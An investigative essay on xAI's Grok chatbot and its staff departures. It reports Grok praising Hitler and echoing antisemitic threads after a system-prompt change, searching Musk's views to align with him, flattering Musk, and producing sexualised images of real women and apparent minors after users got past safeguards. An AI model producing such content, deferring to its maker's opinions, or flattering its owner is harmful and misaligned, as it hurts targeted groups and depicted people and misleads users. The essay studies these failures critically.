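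At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated the code that gave instructions to Grok's account on X. The next day Grok praised Hitler. A troll using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in floods in Texas "future fascists". Grok said that people with such surnames, which it described as often Jewish, kept appearing in "anti-white" activism. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best at dealing with the problem, it answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". When asked why, it wrote of rounding people up, stripping them of rights and "camps and worse". It also called itself "MechaHitler", after an enemy in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. During the same episode it wrote obscene insults about Poland's prime minister, and Poland's digital minister said he would ask the European Union to investigate.

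xAI stopped Grok's text replies that day. It later said that the update had been live for 16 hours, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Pacific time. Its staff had noticed the replies "on the morning of July 8", so Grok kept posting for roughly three hours or more after they knew of the problem. Removing the offending posts took longer.

Also on 8 July, xAI deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In a statement that CBS News quoted, the company said it now blocked hate speech before Grok posted it, and credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it find where Grok's training needed work. Yaccarino resigned on 9 July. The same day, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card.

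Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". The company explained that Monday's update had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. Engineers ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see whether the behaviour changed, and traced the problem to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instructed it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third instructed it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

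xAI concluded that these lines had together led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values". If a thread already contained hate speech, Grok reinforced it when it should have refused. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

This account fits the Steinberg replies, which echoed a hostile thread, and what outside experts said about prompts. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he was unsurprised, because chatbots learn from unfiltered online text and do not "precisely understand their system prompts".

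xAI attributed the failure to code separate from the underlying model. But on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative (2025). The two explanations are partly compatible, because an instruction to imitate a hostile thread can produce praise of Hitler only if the model has learned to write such things and its post-training has not suppressed them firmly enough. Devin Kim, the dismissed engineer, has since offered a rival explanation.

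xAI's list of causes also omitted the instruction about politically incorrect claims that it had deleted on the day of the incident. One of the old lines it did blame was very similar. The company presented that line as a leftover that had returned by accident, yet it expressed much the same aim as the change Musk had just promoted. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect statements if evidence supported them.

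xAI's May safeguards were poorly suited to this kind of failure. Reviewing every edit to the prompt does not necessarily catch an update elsewhere in the code that brings old wording back. xAI would have needed to test the complete system on hostile threads before releasing the update, but it ran its ablations only after the replies had appeared.

Grok 4 had similar problems within days of its launch. Users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its opinion on a disputed subject. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". On 15 July xAI explained that the model had no surname and had picked up a viral meme. xAI also said that, when asked for an opinion, the model had reasoned that an AI has none and had looked for its maker's views "to align itself with the company".

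xAI fixed both problems by changing the system prompt again. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) traced the changes on GitHub. One new line required that responses "must stem from your independent analysis", and another told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Outsiders could check the repair because xAI had kept its promise to publish its prompts. However, the questions that exposed the faults were as simple as "What is your surname?", and a tester could have asked them before the launch.

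### Companions and flattery

That same month xAI introduced companions, animated characters that talk with users. Ani is a sexualised anime woman. Bad Rudy, a version of a red panda character, insulted users and tried to recruit them into a gang that would spread chaos, until complaints led xAI to tone it down. xAI had designed the characters to behave this way, and nobody had tampered with a prompt, so reviewing code changes would not address the emotional dependence that worried Barak. That concern raises the question of whether a company should offer the product at all.

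In November 2025, around the release of Grok 4.1, Grok began to flatter Musk. It judged him fitter than LeBron James and more handsome than Brad Pitt. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated the chatbot. Many users did ask absurd questions once they noticed the pattern, but others reported that Grok had praised him in reply to prompts on unrelated subjects, which his explanation does not cover.

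### Sexual images of real people

X users could reply to someone's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would publicly post an altered version. Reports of this began in May 2025. In July, xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator whose "Spicy" mode allowed nudity, and users immediately got past its safeguards against fake nudes of real people. By late December, people were replying to photographs with large numbers of such requests, mostly about women and girls.

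Several counts give an idea of the scale:

- On 2 January 2026 Reuters found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis within ten minutes.
- An analysis of 24 hours on 5 and 6 January estimated that Grok was producing 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, about 84 times the figure for the five leading deepfake websites.
- In a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January, about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

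The hourly figure comes from the height of the trend and covers a broad category, so it does not show how many images were illegal or how many Grok produced in an ordinary week.

xAI did not identify a bad update this time. X said that it would treat people who used Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it themselves, which placed the responsibility on users. Musk wrote on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. Other evidence makes that hard to accept as a description of what Grok had produced. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, recovered 800 pieces of content made with Grok's website and app, and judged that almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activities. Its reviewers had to estimate ages from appearance. By March, Irish police had 244 investigations into images from Grok, about half of them related to child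 sexual abuse material.

The company tightened access in stages. On 9 January it limited Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers, but everyone could still use X's "Edit image" button and the separate Grok app. On 14 January it announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing. Later that month, journalists found that verified users and app users still could. Grok Imagine became a paid feature in March. In June, *Wired* reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. Some of xAI's safety staff left around the time of the scandal.

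Governments and regulators responded far more strongly than they had to Grok's text failures.

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok, then restored access by 1 February |
| January 2026 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Union | Opened investigations |
| January 2026 | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation into possible breaches of state law |
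| February 2026 | Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices and summoned Musk to an April hearing, which he did not attend |
| February 2026 | British and Irish data-protection regulators | Opened investigations |
| March 2026 | City of Baltimore | Sued xAI under consumer-protection law |
| June 2026 | Canada's privacy commissioner | Found that Grok's image generation had violated privacy law |

Individuals have also sued, including Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children; three teenagers from Tennessee; and Jess Asato, a British member of parliament. In August 2026 a woman sued under the name Jane Doe, alleging that xAI had trained Grok on images of her abuse as a small child.

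### xAI's defence and the limits of the inference

xAI has always wanted Grok to refuse less than other chatbots. When it introduced Grok in 2023, it described a product with "a rebellious streak" that would answer almost anything. Musk argues that having fewer guardrails makes Grok "maximally truth-seeking", and that training an AI to be "woke" amounts to training it to lie. When Grok gave instructions for making cocaine, he said that the information was already on the public web. The company even offered an "Unhinged Mode" whose replies, by its own description, were "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive".

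On this view, an offensive reply to an adult who asked for one is not a failure, so critics cannot count such replies as evidence of negligence. That is a reasonable defence of Unhinged Mode, and arguably of the companions, but not of the other incidents. The line in the February prompt made Grok less candid about Musk, and in May users who asked about baseball got propaganda they had not requested. xAI itself called the July replies horrific. The women and children in the altered photographs had not chosen to use Grok.

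All of these were failures of product safety or of control over changes to the product. A chatbot could praise Hitler whether or not its developer had tested it thoroughly for catastrophic risk, so the posts of 8 July are not evidence that xAI had skipped its dangerous-capability evaluations.

The weak control over changes does matter for catastrophic risk, though, because some safeguards depend on the same controls. The honesty instruction in Grok 4's system prompt works only while it stays in place. In 2025, people changed Grok's prompt without approval in February and May, and an update accidentally altered its instructions in July.

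xAI's reliance on users to find faults is also riskier for some dangers than for others. Users saw the Hitler posts within hours because Grok made them in public, and xAI could delete them. If Grok gave someone usable instructions for a weapon in a private conversation, no other user would see it, and a later correction to the prompt would not take the instructions back.

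## The case that the exits were ordinary turnover or Musk's doing

Grok's scandals overlapped with most of the departures, but several of xAI's founders and executives appear to have had unrelated reasons to leave, including illness, exhaustion, better offers and disagreements with Musk over products or money. Babuschkin is the only founder on record as giving safety as a reason.

Ordinary turnover is a reasonable explanation for the exits of 2024 and 2025, but there is much better evidence that Musk's decisions contributed to those of early 2026.

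### What the founders wrote

Yang's reason is the clearest. According to Tangermann, in *Cofounders Fleeing Elon Musk's xAI*, he has Lyme disease and stepped back to concentrate on his health. He stayed on as an informal adviser, which would be odd for someone who had fallen out with the company.

Wu wrote that he would miss "the people, the warrooms, and all those battles we have fought together", as The Daily Beast quoted him, and thanked Musk for "believing in the mission". The Decoder noted that he was leaving soon after the scandal over sexual images, but wrote that the two were probably unconnected because his farewell was warm.

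Ba was just as friendly. He was "so proud" of the team and called its people and camaraderie "the real treasures", according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team*. He also wrote of recalibrating "my gradient", a machine-learning joke about the direction in which training adjusts a model. He thought self-improving AI was close and expected 2026 to be the "most consequential" year for the future of the human species. That could include the dangers of such AI, but he mentioned none and sounded excited.

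Pohlen mainly sounded tired. He told his colleagues that "no one burns the midnight oil better" and thanked Musk for taking him on (Business Today, 2026). He planned first to "sleep for more than 8h", then to write down what he had learned and think about what to do next.

The coverage includes no farewell statements from Kosic, Szegedy, Dai, Kroiss or Nordeen, but Kosic's return to OpenAI and Szegedy's move to Morph Labs look like normal career moves.

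### Rival offers and the SpaceX purchase

xAI's founders could have found well-paid work almost anywhere in the industry. Meta reportedly offered packages of up to $300 million over four years to keep its best AI researchers, according to The Next Web. Founders could also raise money for companies of their own. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024, and by September his start-up had raised $1 billion, or about $100 million per employee, as Fortune (2024) noted.

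Rivals recruited staff from xAI. OpenAI hired Uday Ruddarraju, who oversaw infrastructure engineering at X and xAI, and his colleague Michael Dalton, according to a Financial Times report that The Irish Times (2025) republished. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching engineers to obtain its code and data-centre secrets. OpenAI called the suit harassment.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI also made it easier for some executives to leave. Outlook Business reported that investors would receive 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, and that some xAI executives could take $75.46 in cash instead. The two options were equal in value if a SpaceX share was worth about $527. Executives who qualified for the cash did not need to wait for SpaceX to go public to sell their stock. For someone worn out after three years, that would have removed a strong reason to stay, and it would help explain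 why seven founders left after the purchase on 2 February.

It is unclear which founders, if any, took the cash, or whether those who left had to give up stock. All of them had gone by the end of March, more than two months before SpaceX's shares began trading, so some may have lost money by leaving when they did. I found no new employer for any of the seven in the coverage. Researchers often wait before announcing a new job, but so far there is better evidence that rivals hired xAI's staff than that they hired the founders who left in 2026.

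### Musk's account

Musk presented the February exits as a consequence of growth. On 11 February, the day after Ba's announcement, he told staff that xAI would have four main areas. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) listed these as Grok's chat and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," Musk said. On X he wrote that a growing company's structure "must evolve just like any living organism" and that this had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people".

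He also told the meeting that some people are better suited to the early stages of a company than to the later ones, according to a New York Times report paraphrased in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Musk did not name the people he had parted with. Wu and Ba announced their exits before he presented the new structure, so he may have pushed them out to make way for it or reorganised because they had left. Tangermann could not determine whether the founders had left voluntarily.

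By March Musk was more critical. On the day Zhang announced his departure, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. "Same thing happened with Tesla," he added, according to Futurism. This fits poorly with his February description of people who were good at the early stage and whom the company had outgrown, because he was now saying that the early stage itself had gone wrong.

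Musk had an interest in calling the exits a planned reorganisation, because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would find a plan more reassuring than a walkout. He does not seem to have planned for the size of the loss. In March he apologised to people xAI had turned down, and he and a colleague searched rejected applications for candidates. xAI's recruiters contacted some of these people again, often offering better pay, according to the Financial Times.

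### The pressure to catch up

The best evidence that Musk forced some founders out comes from a Financial Times report rather than from Musk himself, which Reuters summarised in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (Babu, 2026). According to the report, he was unhappy with xAI's coding product and had brought in "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit the company, and they dismissed several employees whose work they judged inadequate.

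Zhang told colleagues he was leaving after Musk blamed him for problems with the coding product and took away his main duties, according to two people familiar with the decision. He did not mention this in his public farewell, where he called his time at xAI a "wild journey" and said he was "excited about next chapter".

If the Financial Times was right, Zhang's exit had little to do with safety. He ran Imagine, the product behind many of the sexual images, but Musk faulted him over coding. In *xAI*, an organisation chart last updated in November 2025, Wayt (2025) described Wu and Zhang as two of the company's most important figures and noted that Musk had promoted both that year. Both had left less than four months later.

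Pohlen's rise was even shorter, as he left only weeks after Musk put him in charge of Macrohard. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that xAI then reportedly paused the project. Since Musk had just given him one of the company's biggest projects, Pohlen seems more likely to have quit than to have been dismissed, although Zhang's case shows that Musk could change his mind quickly.

The Financial Times also linked Ba's exit to pressure over performance, but outlets that relayed its report differ on how strong the link was. Outlook Business wrote that tensions in the technical team over demands to improve the model had "triggered" his resignation. In Daily Sabah's *Exodus grows as 2 co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign*, the resignation only "followed" those tensions, which leaves open whether they caused it. Ba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Daily Beast, also citing the Financial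 Times, reported that staff were frustrated with leaders who promised Musk too much.

Long hours added to the strain. Babu reported that researchers were still leaving because Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands had burned them out, and some staff thought the upheaval itself was hurting morale.

### The executives who left in 2025

Keele, the general counsel, left in early August 2025 after about fifteen months. "I love my two toddlers and I don't get to see them enough," he wrote, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Names Former Rocket Scientist New Legal Affairs Head* (2025). He posted the remark with an AI-generated video of a lawyer in a suit screaming while shovelling molten coal.

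Keele also wrote that there was "daylight between our worldviews", meaning his and Musk's, though he praised Musk's vision, commitment and intelligence in the same sentence. This is the nearest any of the three executives came to a public disagreement with Musk. Keele did not explain the remark or immediately respond to Bloomberg. He may have meant politics, since insiders at Musk's companies told the Financial Times that Musk's support for Donald Trump and far-right figures made staff uneasy. But a company's chief lawyer also deals with the legal risks of its products, and the remark could also refer to a disagreement about those.

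Liberatore, the finance chief, stayed at xAI for 102 days. He wrote on LinkedIn that he worked "120+ hours per week". He reportedly helped the company raise $10 billion. In September he joined OpenAI to oversee billions of dollars of spending on AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires xAI’s Former CFO After Abrupt Exit From Musk’s Firm* (2025).

He probably had reasons other than exhaustion. Saeedy and Jin reported in the Wall Street Journal (*Executives at xAI clashed with Musk advisers before departing*, 2025) that several executives left after disputes with Jared Birchall and John Hering, who ran the company day to day while Musk made the final decisions. The executives were worried about the company's management and financial health. Some felt it had no formal chain of command, and some said they left because they thought its financial projections were unrealistic.

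The Journal's sources were anonymous, and Gizmodo's *What's Driving the Turnover at Musk's AI Startup?* pointed out that the newspaper did not say which executives it meant. The Financial Times did name Liberatore, reporting that he was among the executives who clashed with Musk's inner circle over corporate structure and tough financial targets. Alex Spiro, Musk's lawyer, told the Journal that any suggestion of improper finances was "false and defamatory". Spiro was denying misconduct, but a forecast can be unrealistic without being improper.

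Yaccarino resigned from X the day after Grok praised Hitler, so her exit looked like a reaction to the posts. The Financial Times reported that she had grown frustrated with Musk's habit of making decisions alone and with his criticism of her over advertising revenue.

### Founder retention elsewhere

Losing founders is common in AI. By September 2024, only three of OpenAI's eleven founders remained, and one of them, Greg Brockman, was on sabbatical. OpenAI was almost nine years old by then, while xAI lost all eleven of its founders in three years.

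OpenAI kept 3 of its 11 founders over about eight and three-quarter years, an average loss of roughly 14% of the remaining founders each year. xAI still had 8 of 11 at the end of 2025, after two and three-quarter years, a slightly lower loss of about 11% a year. At OpenAI's rate, xAI would still have had about seven in March 2026, but it had none.

Founder retention varies widely at other AI laboratories. All seven people who founded Anthropic in 2021 were still there in 2025. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started in February 2025, lost three co-founders within a year, one to Meta and two to OpenAI. A young laboratory can evidently lose several founders quickly, though Murati herself stayed.

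OpenAI is also an awkward example of ordinary turnover to compare with xAI, because some of its departures may have been about safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that half of the company's AI safety staff had left within several months, and his former colleague Jan Leike criticised its leadership after quitting.

Musk's other companies are a better guide to his role in the departures. In *The exit of Elon Musk's xAI CFO is the latest example* (Estrada, 2025), Michael Morris of Columbia Business School says that turnover among executives reporting directly to Musk at Tesla was 44%, compared with about 9% at Meta, Amazon and Netflix. If these are yearly rates, as turnover figures usually are, a group of eleven would shrink to about two people in three years at the Tesla rate and to about eight at the lower one. Few of the Tesla executives are likely to have left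 over chatbot safety, so Musk's way of managing is enough to produce very high turnover on its own.

Even the Tesla rate does not match how xAI's founders left. At a steady loss of 44% a year, only two or three of them would have remained at the end of 2025, but eight did, and all eight left within three months. Something seems to have changed at the start of 2026. The SpaceX purchase, the reorganisation and the audit all came in those months, but so did the height of the scandal over sexual images, so the timing alone cannot show whether the cause was Musk's management or safety. The reported audit does at least give a specific reason for Zhang's exit.

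Outside observers doubted that ordinary turnover explained the departures. In September 2025, before the main wave of founder exits, Robert Kelley, a professor of management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Estrada that it is unusual for most of a start-up's executives to leave in a short period, because they usually join expecting a large payoff. In February, Nolan called the scale of the departures unusual even for an industry in which researchers often change jobs. The Next Web blamed the way Musk ran the company, but it also assumed that every founder had chosen to leave, which the Financial Times report on Zhang contradicts.

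### When a dispute over products is also about safety

The friendly farewell posts are weaker evidence than they look. Zhang's post was as cheerful as Wu's, and his quarrel with Musk became public only because two people told a newspaper about it. If Wu or Ba had objected to how xAI handled safety, their posts might have been just as friendly.

The reports of tension over performance do not rule out safety as a cause either. Testing a model and adding safeguards take time and staff, which can delay a release. A researcher told to catch up with OpenAI quickly might object that it is impossible, or that it would require cutting back on testing. An outsider would hear of "tension over demands to improve performance" in either case. Ba led both research and safety, so he would have had to deal with that trade-off directly, but this does not show that he argued for caution. Devin Kim has since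 made allegations against him.

The companions are a similar case. According to the Financial Times, Musk was frustrated that they had not attracted as much engagement as he expected. An employee who shared Barak's worry about emotional dependence and so resisted making them more engaging would have been in a dispute about both the product and safety.

Safety also came up in the accounts of the 2025 executives. One person who told the Financial Times about Liberatore's clashes said Musk loyalists were making safety decisions that were "very concerning for people internally". The same person called Liberatore "a business guy, a capitalist", which suggests that his complaints were mostly about money and structure. Morris thought that some executives leave to avoid becoming the "fall guy" when a new project runs into regulators. That motive would be selfish, but the company's safety failures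 would have created it.

Former employees have made both complaints together. One who left in early 2026 told The Verge that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and called safety a "dead org" there, according to Futurism. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* contrasted similar accounts with Musk's talk of reorganisation. However, its sources were unnamed former employees describing the mood at the company, and none was identified as a founder.

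## Igor Babuschkin's exit to fund AI safety

On 13 August 2025 Igor Babuschkin announced that he was leaving xAI to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. He did not criticise xAI. A year later he was running a new company, River AI, which had raised $1.1 billion to help businesses adapt AI models that anyone can download.

### His career and role at xAI

Babuschkin started out in physics and changed fields after AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, convinced him that the most exciting work would be in AI. He gave this account to Hemant Taneja, chief executive of the investment firm General Catalyst, in the firm's *Own Your AI Experience* (2026). At DeepMind he worked on WaveNet, which generates speech, and AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft II* and learned partly by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards for success. He then joined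 OpenAI because he liked its belief in making models larger, and helped with some of its large training runs.

*Co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI departs the company* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Babuschkin led the engineering teams at xAI. He says he first built many of the tools that staff used to launch and manage training runs, and later oversaw much of the infrastructure and product engineering, including work on the Memphis supercomputer, where xAI trains Grok.

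Babuschkin's position matters in judging why he left. Unlike Barak and Marks, who criticized xAI from outside in July 2025, he was in a position to know whether the company had tested Grok 4 before releasing it. He also shared responsibility for Grok's engineering, and in February 2025 he had publicly defended xAI's controls over Grok's system prompt. If he had doubts about safety at xAI, they would have been partly about work he oversaw.

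### The farewell post

Babuschkin announced his exit in a long post on X that opened with his first meeting with Musk. They had "talked for hours about AI and what the future might hold", he wrote, and agreed that the world needed a new AI company "with a different kind of mission". By early 2023, he explained, he believed that AI would soon reason better than people, and had wondered how to make sure that people used it for good. Musk had been warning about the dangers of AI for years. On this account, concern about safety was part of why Babuschkin helped start xAI, so it cannot by itself explain why he left.

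Most of the post was about his pride in the team. He told a story about the Memphis supercomputer, which industry veterans had said xAI could not build on its schedule. When the machines would not communicate properly, Musk and the infrastructure team flew to Memphis and worked through the night until they found a wrong setting. Babuschkin wrote that Musk had taught him to dig into technical problems himself and to work with a "maniacal sense of urgency". He said that leaving made him feel like a parent who had just dropped a child off at college.

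He then described a recent dinner with Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Tegmark showed him a photo of his young sons and asked how people could build AI safely so that their children would flourish. The question moved Babuschkin, whose parents had left Russia to give their children a better life. According to Storyboard18, the dinner inspired his new firm.

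Babuschkin also gave a technical reason for caring about safety. His work on AlphaStar had shown him how powerful reinforcement learning becomes at large scale. He expected the most advanced models to act as agents, carrying out longer and more varied tasks by themselves, and thought this would make safety research critical. He was concerned about the direction of the whole field and did not tie his concern to Grok.

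Babuschkin left out any criticism of xAI. He did not mention the missing system card, the complaints from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, or the day in July when Grok praised Hitler. He also did not defend the company's safety record, though he had defended its controls in February. He praised xAI for its speed, which its critics thought it had achieved by cutting back on testing. He gave no sign that he meant this praise as a hint of criticism, and engineers who have worked for Musk often praise urgency.

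Musk gave a friendly reply, writing "Thanks for helping build @xAI!" and "We wouldn't be here without you" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He can be harsh about people who leave to work against him, so he probably did not take Babuschkin's post as an attack. Still, their polite public exchange is little evidence of what the two men had said to each other in private.

### Babuschkin Ventures

The stated purposes of Babuschkin's firm, Babuschkin Ventures, were to support research on AI safety and to invest in start-ups building AI and "agentic systems" that "advance humanity". Headlines focused on the first purpose. Reuters called it an "AI safety investment firm" in its headline, although the article mentioned both.

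The two aims can conflict, since start-ups that build AI agents contribute to the trend that Babuschkin said made safety research critical. An investor can reasonably fund research on the risks while backing companies whose products he considers useful. But a venture capital firm buys stakes in companies and hopes to sell them at a profit, while much safety research produces nothing to sell and depends on grants or donations. Babuschkin did not explain how much money he had, where it would come from or how he would divide it. Outlook Business' *Igor Babuschkin Quits Elon Musk’s xAI to Launch AI-Safety-Focused Venture Capital Firm* said the industry would be looking for details of his first partners and investments.

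As of late 2026, no named grant or investment by Babuschkin Ventures had appeared in coverage of Babuschkin's work. When Taneja introduced him in August 2026, he listed his career as "DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and now River" and left the firm out. The firm may have done more than is known, since private investors need not announce what they fund and some recipients of small research grants never publicise them. But there is no public evidence that it has become an important source of money for safety research.

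### River AI

Babuschkin's main known project since leaving xAI is River AI, which he incorporated in Nevada in April 2026, about eight months after his exit. Stanciuc (2026), in *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own*, reported on 11 August that General Catalyst and AMP PBC had led its first large investment round. Axios (2026) confirmed that Nvidia, AMD Ventures, Y Combinator and Temasek also took part. The $1.1 billion is a very large sum for a four-month-old company and suggests that investors expected River to compete in training AI.

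River sells a service that lets customers adapt open-weight models to their own data. The developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others can download and change them. One method River offers is LoRA, which makes the process cheaper by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Customers pay for the text they process and do not need to run their own computers. River claims that a customer can set up a complex reinforcement learning run in 15 to 20 minutes, but Stanciuc pointed out that nobody outside the company had tested its performance claims.

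The company's stated purpose is to spread control over AI. Babuschkin told Taneja he had always wanted diversity in the field: "It can't be one large company that controls everything". His work on Grok convinced him that models would keep getting more powerful while a few big companies owned them, and he wondered what that would mean for everyone else. He also argued that models learn from what all of humanity has written, so developers should give the results away. River intends to train its own models and publish their weights.

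This is arguably a concern about safety in a broad sense, because a company or government that alone controlled very capable AI could abuse its power. It differs from the concern in his farewell post, which was about what increasingly capable agents might do. The word "safety" does not appear in the published interview. He mentioned one security risk, that a developer could hide unwanted behaviours in a model's weights, as a reason for the United States to make better open models than China's.

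River's plans would also make some existing safeguards harder to apply. When xAI runs Grok on its own computers, it can filter requests about biological weapons and correct the system prompt after a failure. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this for copies that others have downloaded. Babuschkin also wants models to keep learning from each user's conversations, which would make the results of pre-release tests outdated. Supporters of open models answer that outside researchers can examine them more thoroughly than closed ones, and that having only a few closed laboratories is itself dangerous. People who care about safety disagree about open models, so River's business does not prove that Babuschkin has lost interest in safety. But in August 2025, most people would not have considered adapting models for businesses to be safety research.

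### Leaving for safety work and leaving over safety

Babuschkin could have left xAI to work on AI safety without thinking the company was unsafe. He may only have wanted to spend his time and money on the subject. The claim that he left because xAI was unsafe would be true only if he objected to how the company tested, released or controlled its models, and this objection contributed to his decision to leave.

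People who think xAI's conduct drove him out can point to the timing. He left five weeks after Grok praised Hitler and xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and about a month after Barak and Marks complained. Storyboard18 wrote that his exit followed a "turbulent period" for the company. He then announced a firm devoted partly to AI safety, the subject on which critics had attacked xAI.

The timing of Babuschkin's exit is not strong evidence that he left over safety. Grok had already caused scandals in February and May 2025, so an exit in almost any month that year would have followed one fairly closely. Yaccarino, Liberatore and Keele left during the same weeks, and most of what is known about their reasons concerns money, management and exhaustion. Babuschkin announced his firm on his last day, so he had probably been thinking about leaving for some time, perhaps since before the July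 scandal. He left a week before xAI published its first model card and its finished risk management framework. He oversaw much of the engineering, so he may well have known they were coming, which would make their absence an unlikely reason for him to resign.

His dinner with Tegmark does not suggest a break with Musk either. The Future of Life Institute has criticised xAI, but Musk gave it $10 million for safety research in 2015 and signed its March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. A founder of xAI could talk to Tegmark about children and the future of AI without either of them seeing it as disloyal.

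A better argument is that he could have stayed and built up safety research at xAI if he thought it was becoming critical. As chief engineer he had the authority, the staff and one of the world's largest computing clusters to do so, and the Future of Life Institute later found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. His decision to fund the work from outside may mean that he thought he could not do it well inside. But it could equally mean that he wanted to support many projects rather than one, preferred independence, or no longer wanted to work at Musk's pace. He could have had any of these reasons without thinking xAI reckless.

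Other evidence suggests that new work attracted him. Outlook Business treated his exit as part of the competition for AI talent and as an example of senior engineers moving from building products to investing and supporting research. He told Taneja that an idea had excited him before each career move: DeepMind's early results, OpenAI's large models, the chance to build reasoning models at xAI, and now open models. He still spoke proudly of xAI, saying its team had done "really powerful work with Grok".

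That interview is limited evidence. General Catalyst had just invested in River, and it edited and published the conversation to celebrate the deal, so it had no reason to ask Babuschkin about Grok's failures. He also had reason to make his career sound like a natural path to his latest company. His praise of xAI a year after leaving is still some evidence, because he could have focused on River and said less about his former employer.

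Public evidence supports the first claim, that he left at least partly to work on safety, because he said so on the day and gave reasons. That evidence is a little weaker now that his known efforts have gone into River and nothing has been reported about the firm's safety grants. There is no direct evidence for the second claim. He has not publicly criticized how xAI handled safety, and no colleague has said on the record that he complained in private. An internal objection to the release of Grok 4, or a message in which he gave xAI's practices as a reason for leaving, would change that. Without such evidence, his exit shows that one of xAI's most senior engineers thought AI safety deserved more money and attention, but not whether he thought xAI was neglecting it.

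## The case that safety staff left because safety was neglected

Babuschkin and most of the other co-founders had jobs in which safety was at most one concern among several. A few other employees worked on safety directly, and three of the most senior among them announced in December 2025 that they were leaving. If neglect of safety drove anyone out of xAI, it was most likely these three. Former colleagues have told reporters that the company neglected safety, but no press account quotes any of the three giving that as their reason for leaving.

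### The size and position of the team

The best figure for the size of xAI's AI safety team comes from the Washington Post. In early February 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users, but led to Grok*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported, citing two people, that the team had "just two or three people for most of 2025". Its task was to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of members.

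The few names on the public record fit that count. Norman Mu led the team, and his profile on the social network Bluesky read "AI Safety @ xAI". Two more names come from *Kim v. X.AI Corp*, the complaint that Devin Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed on 9 June 2026. Kim says that he joined the team full time in July 2025, two months before his dismissal, and that Alex Pan also belonged to it. Kim also mentions presenting his work to "other members" without naming them, so the team may have been slightly larger that summer. Pan was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley while working at xAI. He had written the paper on WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge that xAI uses in its model cards, with Hendrycks and others.

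Hendrycks, the outside adviser, took a salary of $1 and held no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor page for a Singapore conference on AI. He had no financial reason to defend the company, but nothing suggests he could delay a release.

Ba led both research and safety, so the people checking Grok for dangers probably answered to the same man as the people making it more capable. Kim alleges that Ba was hostile to safety work.

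The figure of two or three leaves out some people who dealt with harmful content. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a separate small group of senior leaders who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. X had its own safety teams, but their members struggled to find out which xAI team to contact with concerns. They also had little or no oversight of what Grok posted, according to people at the two companies who spoke to CNN.

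Even so, the AI safety team had a lot to test. In its December 2025 framework, xAI divided the behaviours it tests for into abuse potential, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks; concerning propensities, such as deceiving users; and dual-use capabilities, such as hacking. Engineers elsewhere in the company may have run some of those tests, but two or three people alone could not have examined each new Grok model in much depth.

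### The exits of December 2025

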